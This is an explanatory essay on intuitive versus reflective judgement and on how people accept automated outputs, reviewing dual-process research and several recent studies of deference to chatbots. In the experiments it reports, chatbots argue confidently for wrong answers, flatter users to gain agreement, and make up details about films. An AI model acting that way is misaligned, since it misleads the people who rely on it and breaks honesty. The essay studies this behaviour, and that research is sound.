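# Reflection and Heuristic Judgement When People Interpret Automated Outputs

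## Two kinds of thinking, and what it means to reflect on a machine's output

An automated output is a score, alert, recommendation or answer that a machine produces and a person has to interpret. The person can judge it quickly from a few cues or review it deliberately, before or after acting on it. Psychologists have studied the difference between these two kinds of thinking since the 1970s, mostly with puzzles and reasoning tasks rather than machines, and they still disagree about how fundamental it is.

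A nurse on a hospital ward sees an alert marking one patient as being at high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The nurse thinks "the system is usually right", rings the doctor and goes on with the round. This is a *heuristic judgement*. It is quick, takes little effort and uses very little evidence, in this case the software's reputation and nothing about the patient. On another night, the same nurse stops at the alert and wonders what set it off. The patient's heart rate is high, but the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, and temperature and blood pressure are normal. The nurse might still ring the doctor, or might wait and measure again in twenty minutes. Either choice involves *reflection*, because the nurse has re-examined the alert before deciding.

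Whether the nurse did better the second time depends on whether the patient had sepsis. If so, the quick call brought the doctor sooner.

### A first answer and its correction

The best-known problem in which a little reflection can correct a quick answer is one that the psychologist Shane Frederick made famous in 2005 in his Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

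For most people 0.10 comes to mind almost at once, since 1.10 falls so neatly into 1.00 and 0.10. Those two prices do add up to the right total. But a bat at 1.00 costs only 0.90 more than a ball at 0.10, and the difference has to be 1.00. To get it right, call the price of the ball *b*. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, and

$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2b = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = 0.05$$

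The ball costs 0.05 and the bat 1.05.

Correcting the answer requires both rejecting 0.10 and finding 0.05. A person who tests 0.10 against the price difference will see that it fails, but may still not know the right answer. In *What Is Reflective Reasoning?*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd describes the typical case as stepping back from a first intuition that seems plausible, and then either endorsing it or arriving at a new response, so a person can reflect and still keep the first answer. Byrd adds that reflection sometimes ends in plainly false judgements, and sometimes leaves people more biased than before.

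Part of the explanation may be that deliberate thinking serves several functions. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four: controlling responses, generating them, justifying them, and regulation. A person can put real effort into justifying an answer they were going to give anyway, and this will look a lot like checking, both to an observer and to the person doing it.

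The bat-and-ball problem is also misleading in one respect as a model of the nurse's situation, because it was designed to make the first answer wrong. Evans and Stanovich (2013) write in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that the founders of this research tradition deliberately designed tasks that set two responses against each other. Such tasks can show what happens when a quick answer and a considered one disagree, but not how often that happens on a ward, where most alerts might be right.

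### What separates Type 1 from Type 2

Evans and Stanovich are the main defenders of the view that the quick answer and its correction come from different kinds of thinking. They define *Type 1 processing* as autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes almost no demand on working memory, the small mental workspace in which people hold and manipulate information. *Type 2 processing* needs working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from what one takes to be true. Testing 0.10 requires decoupling because one has to suppose that it is the price and see what would follow, without believing it. The nurse does the same when she supposes that the alert is false and asks what the chart would then look like.

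Popular books call the two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2. Stanovich introduced those labels in 1999, but both psychologists have since dropped them because they suggest two separate mechanisms in the mind. Type 1 covers varied processes, including conditioning, some emotional responses, any mental modules people are born with, and skills practised until they become automatic.

On this account, the other features people attribute to the two types are only correlates. Type 1 thinking tends to be fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and Type 2 thinking tends to be slow, conscious, rule-based and correct, but all of these tendencies have exceptions. Speed matters most to anyone studying how people read automated outputs, because it is so easy to measure. Evans and Stanovich point out that a person can do Type 2 thinking slowly and carefully, or quickly and casually. A nurse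 who glances at two readings and draws a conclusion in five seconds has done some Type 2 thinking, while one who took a minute to accept an alert only because the phone rang has not. The effort people put in varies continuously, and partly with personality. One common questionnaire, the Need for Cognition scale, measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

Whether an answer is correct doesn't reliably show which type of thinking produced it, either. Evans and Stanovich call it a persistent fallacy that Type 1 processing produces all the bad answers and Type 2 all the good ones. They argue that the success of quick thinking depends on the environment. A *benign* environment offers useful cues that people have had a lot of practice with. A *hostile* one lacks those cues, or has cues that other people have arranged for their own advantage, as advertisers do. By that definition, a chatbot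 that words its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones creates a hostile environment, at least for readers who judge answers by their fluency.

Evans and Stanovich hold a *default-interventionist* view, in which Type 1 processing supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. Steven Sloman and others think both types run in parallel from the start, with any conflict resolved afterwards. Whether a person intervenes depends partly on the feeling of rightness, which is the confidence that comes with a first answer. Later work, such as Gordon Pennycook's three-stage model, explains more about what triggers intervention.

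Their best evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people in 1983 whether conclusions followed from their premises. Over three experiments, people accepted 89% of arguments that were valid and believable, and 10% of those that were neither. When logic and belief conflicted, belief had more influence: people accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Later experimenters put people under time pressure, or gave them something to hold in memory while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief grew, as one would expect if the load had disrupted Type 2 processing and left Type 1 alone. If the load had only made the task harder, answers should have become more like guesses. People with higher cognitive ability suppressed the belief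 bias only when the instructions told them to reason logically, so people who are able to reflect evidently don't always do so.

### The case against two types

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul published one of the most detailed attacks on the two-type view of thinking in 2009. *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, 2011) summarises their argument that the properties said to separate the two systems are matters of degree and do not consistently occur together, and that nobody has shown that the systems can work independently. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer point out that six either-or properties, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the properties always occurred together, every thought would fit one of just two combinations.

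Evans and Stanovich accept that some thinking mixes properties associated with the two types. They reply that no theorist ever predicted otherwise, and that distinguishing two types requires only one property that divides them cleanly, while the others can correlate loosely. They also say that critics who raise differences of degree have confused types of thinking with styles of Type 2 thinking, which do vary along a scale.

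Kruglanski and Gigerenzer make another argument, which is harder to dismiss. They argue that all judgement follows if–then rules, and that the same rule can work intuitively or deliberately. A baseball player catches a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, usually without knowing it. Sailors learn the same rule as an explicit instruction to watch another boat and change course if the angle stays constant, because that means the boats will collide. Practice can also make a deliberate rule automatic, as when a pianist no longer has to think about the notes. On this view, researchers need to explain how people select a rule. The task and the person's memory narrow the options, and the choice among them then depends on attention, motivation and how well each rule seems to fit, so tired or distracted people end up using the easy ones.

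Evans and Stanovich reply that anything a computer could model follows rules in some sense, so the fact that intuition and deliberation both follow rules cannot settle whether they share a mechanism. That seems right, but the rule-selection account also has a fair explanation of the memory-load experiments, which is that people fall back on the undemanding rule "accept what you believe" when their memory is loaded. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible, citing differences in brain activity and the fact that people who fall for a bias almost never name it as their reason. On one classic logic puzzle, people instead justify the biased answer by appealing to logic. These are reasonable grounds for preferring two types, but they don't rule out a single type. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) even says that Evans and Stanovich's final model looks much like the single-process theory they were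 arguing against.

The dispute resumed in 2018. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) restate their case that nobody has shown consciousness, efficiency, intention and control to correlate as the two-type scheme assumes, and that psychologists should abandon the scheme. Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues had replied that this criticism targets a view dual-process theorists no longer hold, and that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh respond that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else predicts nothing, so it cannot support a theory on its own.

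The complaint is stronger against the wording of the defence than against the 2013 theory, which does make predictions, such as that belief bias grows when working memory is loaded. Melnikoff and Bargh are more convincing when they quote their opponents, who say that speed and awareness are not part of the definition but, in paper after paper, go back to describing Type 1 as fast and unconscious and Type 2 as slow and conscious. Researchers make the same mistake when they take a quick click as proof that a person did not think.

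*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people chose 60 times between two stocks. For each choice, they saw predictions from four experts and how often each expert had been right before, for example 80 times out of 100. About half were told to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the rest to take their time and reflect. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and matched the statistically best answer 91% of the time, compared with 87%. Forst and Glöckner then fitted several models to each person's choices, timing and confidence. In both groups, the model that fitted most people best was a network in which the pieces of evidence support or suppress each other all at once until one option comes out ahead. They found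 no sign that the deliberate group had switched to step-by-step rules.

People slowed down and did slightly better, but they apparently did more of the same kind of thinking. However, all the evidence was visible on the screen, and the task had no tempting wrong answer to set aside, which is the situation where the two-type theory expects a difference. With 128 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate shift in strategy. Forst and Glöckner say that their findings are not evidence against the existence of distinct processes.

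### Quick judgements that turn out right

Gigerenzer's research supports the claim that, whatever the mechanism, ignoring information can improve a judgement. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer define a heuristic as a rule for judging with only part of the information, without trying to calculate the best possible answer. One example is *take-the-best*, in which a person choosing between two options looks at the most reliable cue first and, if it favours one option, chooses that option. Another is to assume that the option you recognise is the better one. In two studies they cite, name recognition alone predicted the winners of Wimbledon men's singles matches as well as or better than the official rankings. Experienced handball players judged a game scene better with no time to think than with 45 seconds to inspect it.

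The accuracy of a heuristic depends on how well it fits the environment, which Kruglanski and Gigerenzer call *ecological rationality*. The same is true of elaborate calculation. Take-the-best does well when the cues mostly repeat one another and one is much more reliable than the others, but counting the cues works better when they are independent and about equally reliable.

Helm, McCormick and Reyna report in *Expert Decision making* that cardiologists diagnose chest pain more accurately than general physicians while using fewer pieces of information, and that they mostly make a crude choice between intensive care and sending the patient home. They go by the *gist*, the bottom-line meaning of a case. But people who go by gist also react more to the wording of a case. When researchers described the same treatment choices in terms of either survival or death, residents and experienced physicians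 changed their preferences, while medical students were not measurably affected.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also describe rules about sources. A small child starts out with "if a parent says so, it is correct" and later learns which people to believe about what. "The system is usually right" has the same form. It is a reasonable rule if the system is usually right about cases like the one at hand, and that depends on the system, not on how hard the nurse thought.

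### What the dispute leaves standing

In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, De Neys (2021) concludes that there is not yet good evidence to decide whether thinking involves one process or two, and that the answer would be irrelevant even if we had it. In a follow-up, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) challenges the assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce their own kind of answer. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, welcome this challenge but think it does not go far enough, and they see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation.

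For the nurse, this dispute matters less than most disputes about the mind. Both camps accept that people sometimes go with their first answer and sometimes think it through, that thinking it through takes attention and motivation, and that neither guarantees the right result. "Type 1" can refer to thinking that runs automatically, and "Type 2" to thinking that needs working memory and can set a first answer aside, without assuming that the brain has two systems. But one property of a response can't simply be inferred from another, so a fast response wasn't necessarily thoughtless, and a wrong one wasn't necessarily intuitive.

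*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American philosopher John Dewey's older account of reflection, which does not depend on how many kinds of thinking process there are. Dewey described reflection as "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief, including both the grounds that support it and the conclusions it leads to. A nurse reflecting on the alert would ask which readings produced it, whether they mean what they seem to mean, and what would happen to the patient if the nurse acted on it or did nothing.

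Dewey's definition doesn't specify when reflection happens. Donald Schön, who studied how architects, therapists and other professionals work, separated *reflection-in-action*, which happens during the work while it can still change the result, from *reflection-on-action*, which happens afterwards. Fischer and colleagues focus on reflection-in-action because they want to design questions that a decision-support system could put to a doctor who is still choosing a treatment.

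*Retrospective reflection* is the deliberate re-examination of an output or judgement already in hand. All reflection on an automated output is retrospective, because the alert is there before the nurse starts to think about it. It is *reflection before acting* while the nurse can still change the decision without consequences, and *reflection after acting* once that point has passed. Reflecting before acting can prevent a mistake, but the nurse usually does not know the outcome yet. Reflecting after acting means going over the decision to learn from it or correct it, as when the nurse looks up the next morning whether the patient did have an infection. The outcome may be known by then, but part of the damage may already be done.

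### Following, overriding, and what they fail to reveal

People *follow* an output when they adopt it as their decision, and *override* it when they decide otherwise. *Overreliance* is following wrong outputs, and *underreliance* is overriding correct ones. Lawmakers have paid more attention to overreliance. For example, Article 14 of the European AI Act, which Fischer and colleagues quote, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on them automatically or too much.

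Suppose the ward software gives 100 verdicts of "sepsis" or "no sepsis", of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Because there are only two possible verdicts, overriding a wrong one always produces the right decision. Four nurses with different habits might get the following results. The figures for random overriding are averages.

| Habit | Follows right outputs | Follows wrong outputs (overreliance) | Overrides right outputs (underreliance) | Overrides wrong outputs | Agreement with machine | Correct decisions |
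|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| Overrides ten at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 82 |
| Overrides ten, half of them errors | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90 |
| Overrides exactly the ten errors | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 100 |

Three of these nurses agree with the machine 90% of the time, and they get 82, 90 and 100 decisions right. In general, if a nurse overrides ten of the 100 outputs and *o* is the share of wrong outputs that the nurse follows, the number of correct decisions is

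$$100 - 20\,o$$

which runs from 100 down to 80. An agreement rate of 90% therefore says very little about how well somebody is using the software, even though it happens to equal the software's own accuracy. The nurse who accepts everything does as well as the one who catches half the errors, because that second nurse also throws out five good verdicts along the way.

Splitting the count into overreliance and underreliance, as the table does, shows which mistakes each nurse makes but not whether the nurse reflected. The nurse in the top row might have clicked "accept" a hundred times without reading, an extreme case of what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. But a nurse who went through every chart with care and found the software convincing each time, including the ten times it was wrong, would produce the same row. Overriding the software doesn't show reflection either. A nurse with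 a rule of thumb like "it always goes off after surgery" can override in a second, and if the rule happens to fit the ward, that nurse could get the results in the bottom row without reflecting on a single patient.

To find out whether a person reflected, researchers need evidence of what happened between the output and the decision. They could ask for an answer before the output appears and again afterwards, record which parts of the chart the person opened, or have the person think aloud. The time taken is the easiest evidence to collect, but it needs the most careful interpretation. Forst and Glöckner's deliberate group took almost two-thirds longer than the intuitive group, yet the same model best described most people's decisions in both groups.

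## How people accept an output without examining it

Even when people accept an output quickly, they rely on cues, and four come up repeatedly in the research: what they believe about the system's general reliability, how fluent the wording is, how authoritative the source seems, and whether the output stands as the answer unless somebody changes it. On a ward or in an office, these cues usually occur together, and experimenters have only partly separated them.

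### What people go by

People who assume that a system is usually right can accept its answer over something they already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 420 psychology students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then gave them advice on five. The last piece of advice was always wrong, and concerned a question the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). Some students saw only one line, in which an "LLM Assistant" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) named the wrong answer as correct without giving a reason. Of these students, 17% switched to the wrong answer. Based on the confidence the students had reported, about 3% would have switched by chance.

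The other students chatted with the AI for up to five minutes while it argued for the same wrong answer, and 42% of them switched, 25 points more than with the bare statement. This difference measures the effect of wording only in a broad sense, because a conversation contains arguments as well as fluent sentences. Tone may matter too. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the AI won people over more often when its first message flattered them, even after controlling for how participants had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign the flattery at random, so it might not have caused the agreement.

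People revise their beliefs about a system's reliability if they find out whether its advice was correct. Among students who learned the correct answer after each piece of advice, 25% followed the bare statement from an assistant that had been right four times in a row, and 6% followed one from an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. In another of the experiments, on questions people felt unsure about, a chatting AI persuaded 89% of those without feedback after giving four wrong answers and 90% after giving four right ones.

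It is less clear how authority leads people to accept an output. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that when a model displays text resembling a person's train of thought, readers come to see it as human-like and as knowing more than they do, so they might plausibly defer to it on judgements they would otherwise make themselves. If so, the model's authority comes from how the text is written rather than from credentials. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations in which the AI appealed to authority by citing experts tended, if anything, to persuade fewer people.

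The fourth cue is position. In the terms of Evans and Stanovich's default-interventionist view, an automated output can become the default answer before the person has formed their own. The same applies when a system gives no alert. A nurse whose screen shows no sepsis alert has in effect received the output "nothing wrong here", and has even less reason to examine it.

### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named this kind of acceptance *automation bias* in 1996, in research on aircraft cockpits. It means using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, a person does what the machine recommends without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

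Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which students often missed events that an automated aid failed to announce, and often followed the aid's wrong instructions. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, where they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marker on the map. Half of them had the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Over eight flights there were 100 events, and the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

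Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events that it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a gauge or map in front of them showed that each was wrong. Only one student obeyed none of them.

These students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. Their rule was that the aid is usually right, which was true. They went wrong by applying it when they could easily have checked a more reliable gauge. The error count doesn't show whether they failed to look at the gauge or looked and believed the aid instead.

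The aid still helped students overall, who responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with it, compared with 83.7 without. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, but about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both beginners and experts show automation bias, that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that it results partly from where people direct their attention.

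### A chatbot with the tempting wrong answer

The students in the simulator could check the aid against a gauge, but a person who asks a chatbot to solve a puzzle can check the answer only against their own reasoning. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this case, and the first is the simplest and most informative.

In a laboratory study, 359 people attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the well-known bat-and-ball problem. Each puzzle had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A group of 121 worked alone. The other 238 had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could open it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, always confidently and with a short explanation. Participants were then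 free to enter any answer.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot with the right answer | Chatbot with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Opened the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it, if opened | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Opened and followed, out of all puzzles | – | 50.4% | 42.1% |

The first three rows are Shaw and Nave's results, and the last is the product of the two above it. The 79.8% means that people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer went along with it about four times out of five. At the end of the session, people who had the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people who didn't. Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong chatbot answers went up.

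It would be easy to conclude from the 79.8% that wrong advice ruined four answers in five. It did far less damage than that. People left the chatbot closed on almost half of the puzzles, so they opened it and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of them:

$$0.528 \times 0.798 \approx 0.42$$

When the chatbot was wrong, people followed it on about 42 of every 100 puzzles, but they would have got about 28 of those wrong without it, because its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, and those given the wrong answer got 31.5% right, so the wrong advice caused about 14 extra mistakes per 100 puzzles.

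Some people who gave the chatbot's answer may have already reached it themselves. Someone who thinks "0.10", opens the chatbot to check, and sees 0.10 there counts as having followed it. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before people opened the chatbot, so there is no way to tell how many did this.

Imprecise reporting can also make the effect look too small. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, writes that accuracy rose 25 points when people consulted the chatbot and it was right, and fell 15 points when it was wrong. Those figures are averages over all puzzles, including those where the participant didn't open the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, the loss on the 52.8% of puzzles where people did open it was about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points. By the same reasoning, the gain from right answers was about 46 points.

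The gains also matter for judging whether people were foolish to rely on it. With the chatbot wrong about half the time, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than the 46% of people working alone. If *p* is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, having it available starts to help when

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p) > 45.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.36$$

as long as people go on using it in the same way. The threshold is low because the puzzles are hard for people on their own, and because people were somewhat selective. They overrode 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw but only 7.3% of the right ones, so at least some of them must have been checking. In the flight simulator, where students without help responded correctly to most events, the aid had to be right about 80% of the time to be worth having.

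The rise in confidence looks more worrying. Accuracy rose by about 5 points overall and confidence by nearly 12, so the gap grew by about 6 points. But people didn't know that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and they got no feedback on their performance during the session.

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Its "behavioral signature," they write, is that accuracy goes up when the AI is right and down when it is wrong. But people who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and gave it some weight would show the same pattern, so the pattern measures how much the chatbot changed people's answers rather than whether they thought about them.

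### System 3 and the case against it

The term is part of a larger theory by Shaw and Nave, who argue that dual-process theories assume all thinking happens in the head, whereas people now have some of it done elsewhere. They therefore add a *System 3*, reasoning by AI, to System 1 and System 2. They describe it as external to the brain, automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning that it responds to what the user does. It can contribute to a person's own thinking, prompt it by contradicting a first impression, or replace it.

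The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer, which the bat-and-ball puzzle can illustrate. In *cognitive offloading*, which psychologists were already studying before chatbots, a person hands part of a mental task to a tool and keeps charge of the rest. For example, somebody might set up the equation, have the chatbot solve it, and then check that the two prices differ by 1.00. In *cognitive surrender*, the person reads the puzzle, asks the chatbot and writes down its answer. In *autopilot*, the person passes the question to the AI without taking it in.

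Other researchers also use this distinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes outputs that support the user's judgement from those that replace it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of how generative AI affected students' work on maths problems, contrasts the chatbot with a calculator, which does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out what to calculate.

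The difference between surrender and offloading is harder to measure, because it lies in what people do before they answer. Shaw and Nave classified cases by people's final answers. They pooled their three studies and took every case in which a person consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted a case as surrender if the person followed the wrong answer, and as offloading if the person overrode it and got the puzzle right. Surrender made up 73.2% of cases and offloading 19.7%. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

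This doesn't match their own definitions. A wrong answer accepted after careful checking counts as surrender, and a person who ignores the chatbot and solves the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded. The method also can't be used to judge cases where the chatbot was right, which is when quick acceptance does no harm and is hardest to notice. It's safer to describe the 73.2% as the rate of overreliance among people who chose to ask.

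A more basic objection is that surrender is nothing new. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) point out that people accept a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and that philosophers have long discussed this as epistemic deference, or relying on someone else's judgement about what is true. They expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce the same results. If AI differs only in being faster and always available, that difference of degree doesn't call for a new system of the mind. They also think the word "surrender" is inconsistent with counting AI among people's own cognitive systems, because people surrender to something outside themselves.

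Ganapini and colleagues propose a rival account, "System 0", in which AI is a layer that filters and arranges information before a person starts to think, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. They are right that people often see AI output they didn't ask for, and an experiment with an optional chatbot leaves this out. But the rates at which people followed AI output in these experiments don't help to establish whether such a layer should be called a system of the mind.

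Shaw and Nave tried to distinguish surrender from an ordinary heuristic. They reasoned that if people defer to the AI because they believe it is accurate, showing them its errors should make them defer less. In their third study, feedback combined with payment for correct answers roughly doubled the rate at which people overrode wrong advice, as expected if people were relying on a heuristic. They still followed the wrong answer more often than not, but a few minutes of contrary evidence might well be too little to change a rule learned over years of using software.

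The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues partly tested the prediction about human advisers. In it, 263 people received advice from either the AI model GPT-5 or another participant, described in both cases only as "an advisor". People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. At the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, the rates were already 83% and 50%.

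The experiment shows that people yield more to a fluent AI than to an amateur. It doesn't test whether a confident expert who gave the same explanation would do just as well as the AI, which is the comparison that Ganapini and colleagues had in mind. The humans in the experiment were strangers assigned a position to defend, often on subjects they knew little about, and the AI's messages were about four times as long and much more likely to contain mathematics. Even when the humans had the correct answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon defy gravity.

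On this evidence, we don't need a third system to explain what people did. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's rules about sources already explain their behavior, if many people have learned to believe chatbots about puzzles. "Cognitive surrender" is still a useful name for the extreme case, provided there is some evidence that the person didn't examine the output.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

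The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles were popular ones, so it's hard to tell whether people followed the output or already agreed with it. The experiment also didn't measure whether people declined to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on 3,132 people that fill both gaps.

Marcoccia and colleagues gave every participant the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, or what colour the football team wears in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, did so. It gave the pirate ship a boar's head in one answer, a crocodile in another and a wolf in a third,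 when the correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". In the first experiment, some could also ask the live model. From the second experiment on, people who asked for advice saw one of three recorded answers, so that technical failures could not affect the result. The last three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the final experiment, people with AI saw the advice next to every question whether they wanted it or not.

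| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), advice always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
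| 4, advice always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI advice was available, people almost stopped declining to answer. It made little difference whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically. However, most of those who had to ask did so nearly every time, on about 5.4 of the six questions in Study 2 when no money was at stake. Shaw and Nave's participants asked far less often, but they could try to work out their puzzles, which is impossible with a question about the colour of a uniform.

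The AI's advice must have displaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own, because the share of correct answers fell by about 17 to 20 points when no money was at stake. Replacing "I don't know" with a wrong answer would not have lowered that share. People with AI did about as badly as if they had copied its answers. Of the 18 recorded answers, one (that the turtle in *Momo* is green) was acceptable by the researchers' list, and another, a white uniform with blue trim, was partly right. Copying at random would therefore have scored about 6%, or 11% if the partly right answer counted, and the actual scores were between 7% and 11%.

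People were less accurate with AI but more confident. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence after each question. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Part of the difference could come from people who declined to answer and presumably reported low confidence. But even if they had all reported zero, the average for everyone else without AI would be only about 36.

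Having money at stake helped, though not as Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted. They expected it to make people say "I don't know" more often, and they expected access to AI to weaken this effect. In Study 2, money made no clear difference to how often people said "I don't know". In Study 3, where a reminder appeared with every question, money raised the rate by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, but the difference between these increases was well within chance. People with money at stake also asked for advice less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and got more questions right.

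They still answered far too often for their own good. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering pays on average

$$0.10\,p - 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.10\,(2p - 1)$$

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. In Study 3 with money at stake, people without AI were right on about 45% of the questions they chose to answer, so they were only slightly too bold. People with AI were right on about 17%. Over six questions this comes to an average loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. The sums are small, but so was the whole payment, a basic fee of £0.30.

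The choice of questions rules out some explanations that Shaw and Nave's puzzles left open. Few people would come up with a boar's head on their own, so most people who followed the AI can't have already had the same answer in mind. The AI also almost never gave people the knowledge they lacked, so that can't be why they stopped saying "I don't know".

Marcoccia and colleagues go further and say that the drop can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool they used was indeed unreliable, but participants couldn't know which tool it was because its name never appeared on the screen. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right about the others. Someone used to chatbots like those could reasonably expect a correct answer about a film, and would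 then have had good reason to follow the AI's answer and feel confident in it. The experiments did not measure how accurate participants expected the AI to be, so they can't distinguish participants who had stopped judging for themselves from those who had concluded from past experience that the AI would answer correctly.

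## What makes a person stop and think

Most of the people who accepted an AI's answer about the animal on a pirate ship's bow probably had no answer of their own to compare it with, which may be part of why they accepted it. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) argue in *What makes us think?* that people begin to deliberate when more than one answer comes to mind and they notice that the answers conflict.

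Earlier theories had trouble explaining how deliberation starts. Most treated checking a first answer as Type 2 processing, so a person had to be deliberating already to notice a reason to deliberate. Pennycook and colleagues avoid this circularity by proposing that deliberation is triggered automatically.

### First answers, conflict and deliberation

They explain their three-stage model with a problem about a man called Paul. A study tested 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and Paul was picked at random from these 1,000 people. He lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor?

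In stage one, Type 1 processes produce one or more answers without effort. "Doctor" comes to mind first because Paul fits the stereotype. But the ratio of 995 to 5 is so lopsided that "nurse" also comes to mind, a little later and less strongly.

Stage two is conflict detection. If only one answer came to mind, or if two did and the person missed the disagreement between them, the person accepts the quickest answer after a cursory look. If the person notices the disagreement, even vaguely, they move to stage three and deliberate properly.

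That deliberation can take two forms. In *rationalisation*, the person looks for reasons to keep "doctor" and never seriously considers "nurse". In *decoupling*, the person holds "doctor" back and considers the alternatives, which may lead to "nurse" or to a new answer that combines the first impressions. "Nurse" is the better answer here because the odds before reading the description favour it by 995 to 5, or 199 to 1. The description would have to be 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses to make the two equally likely.

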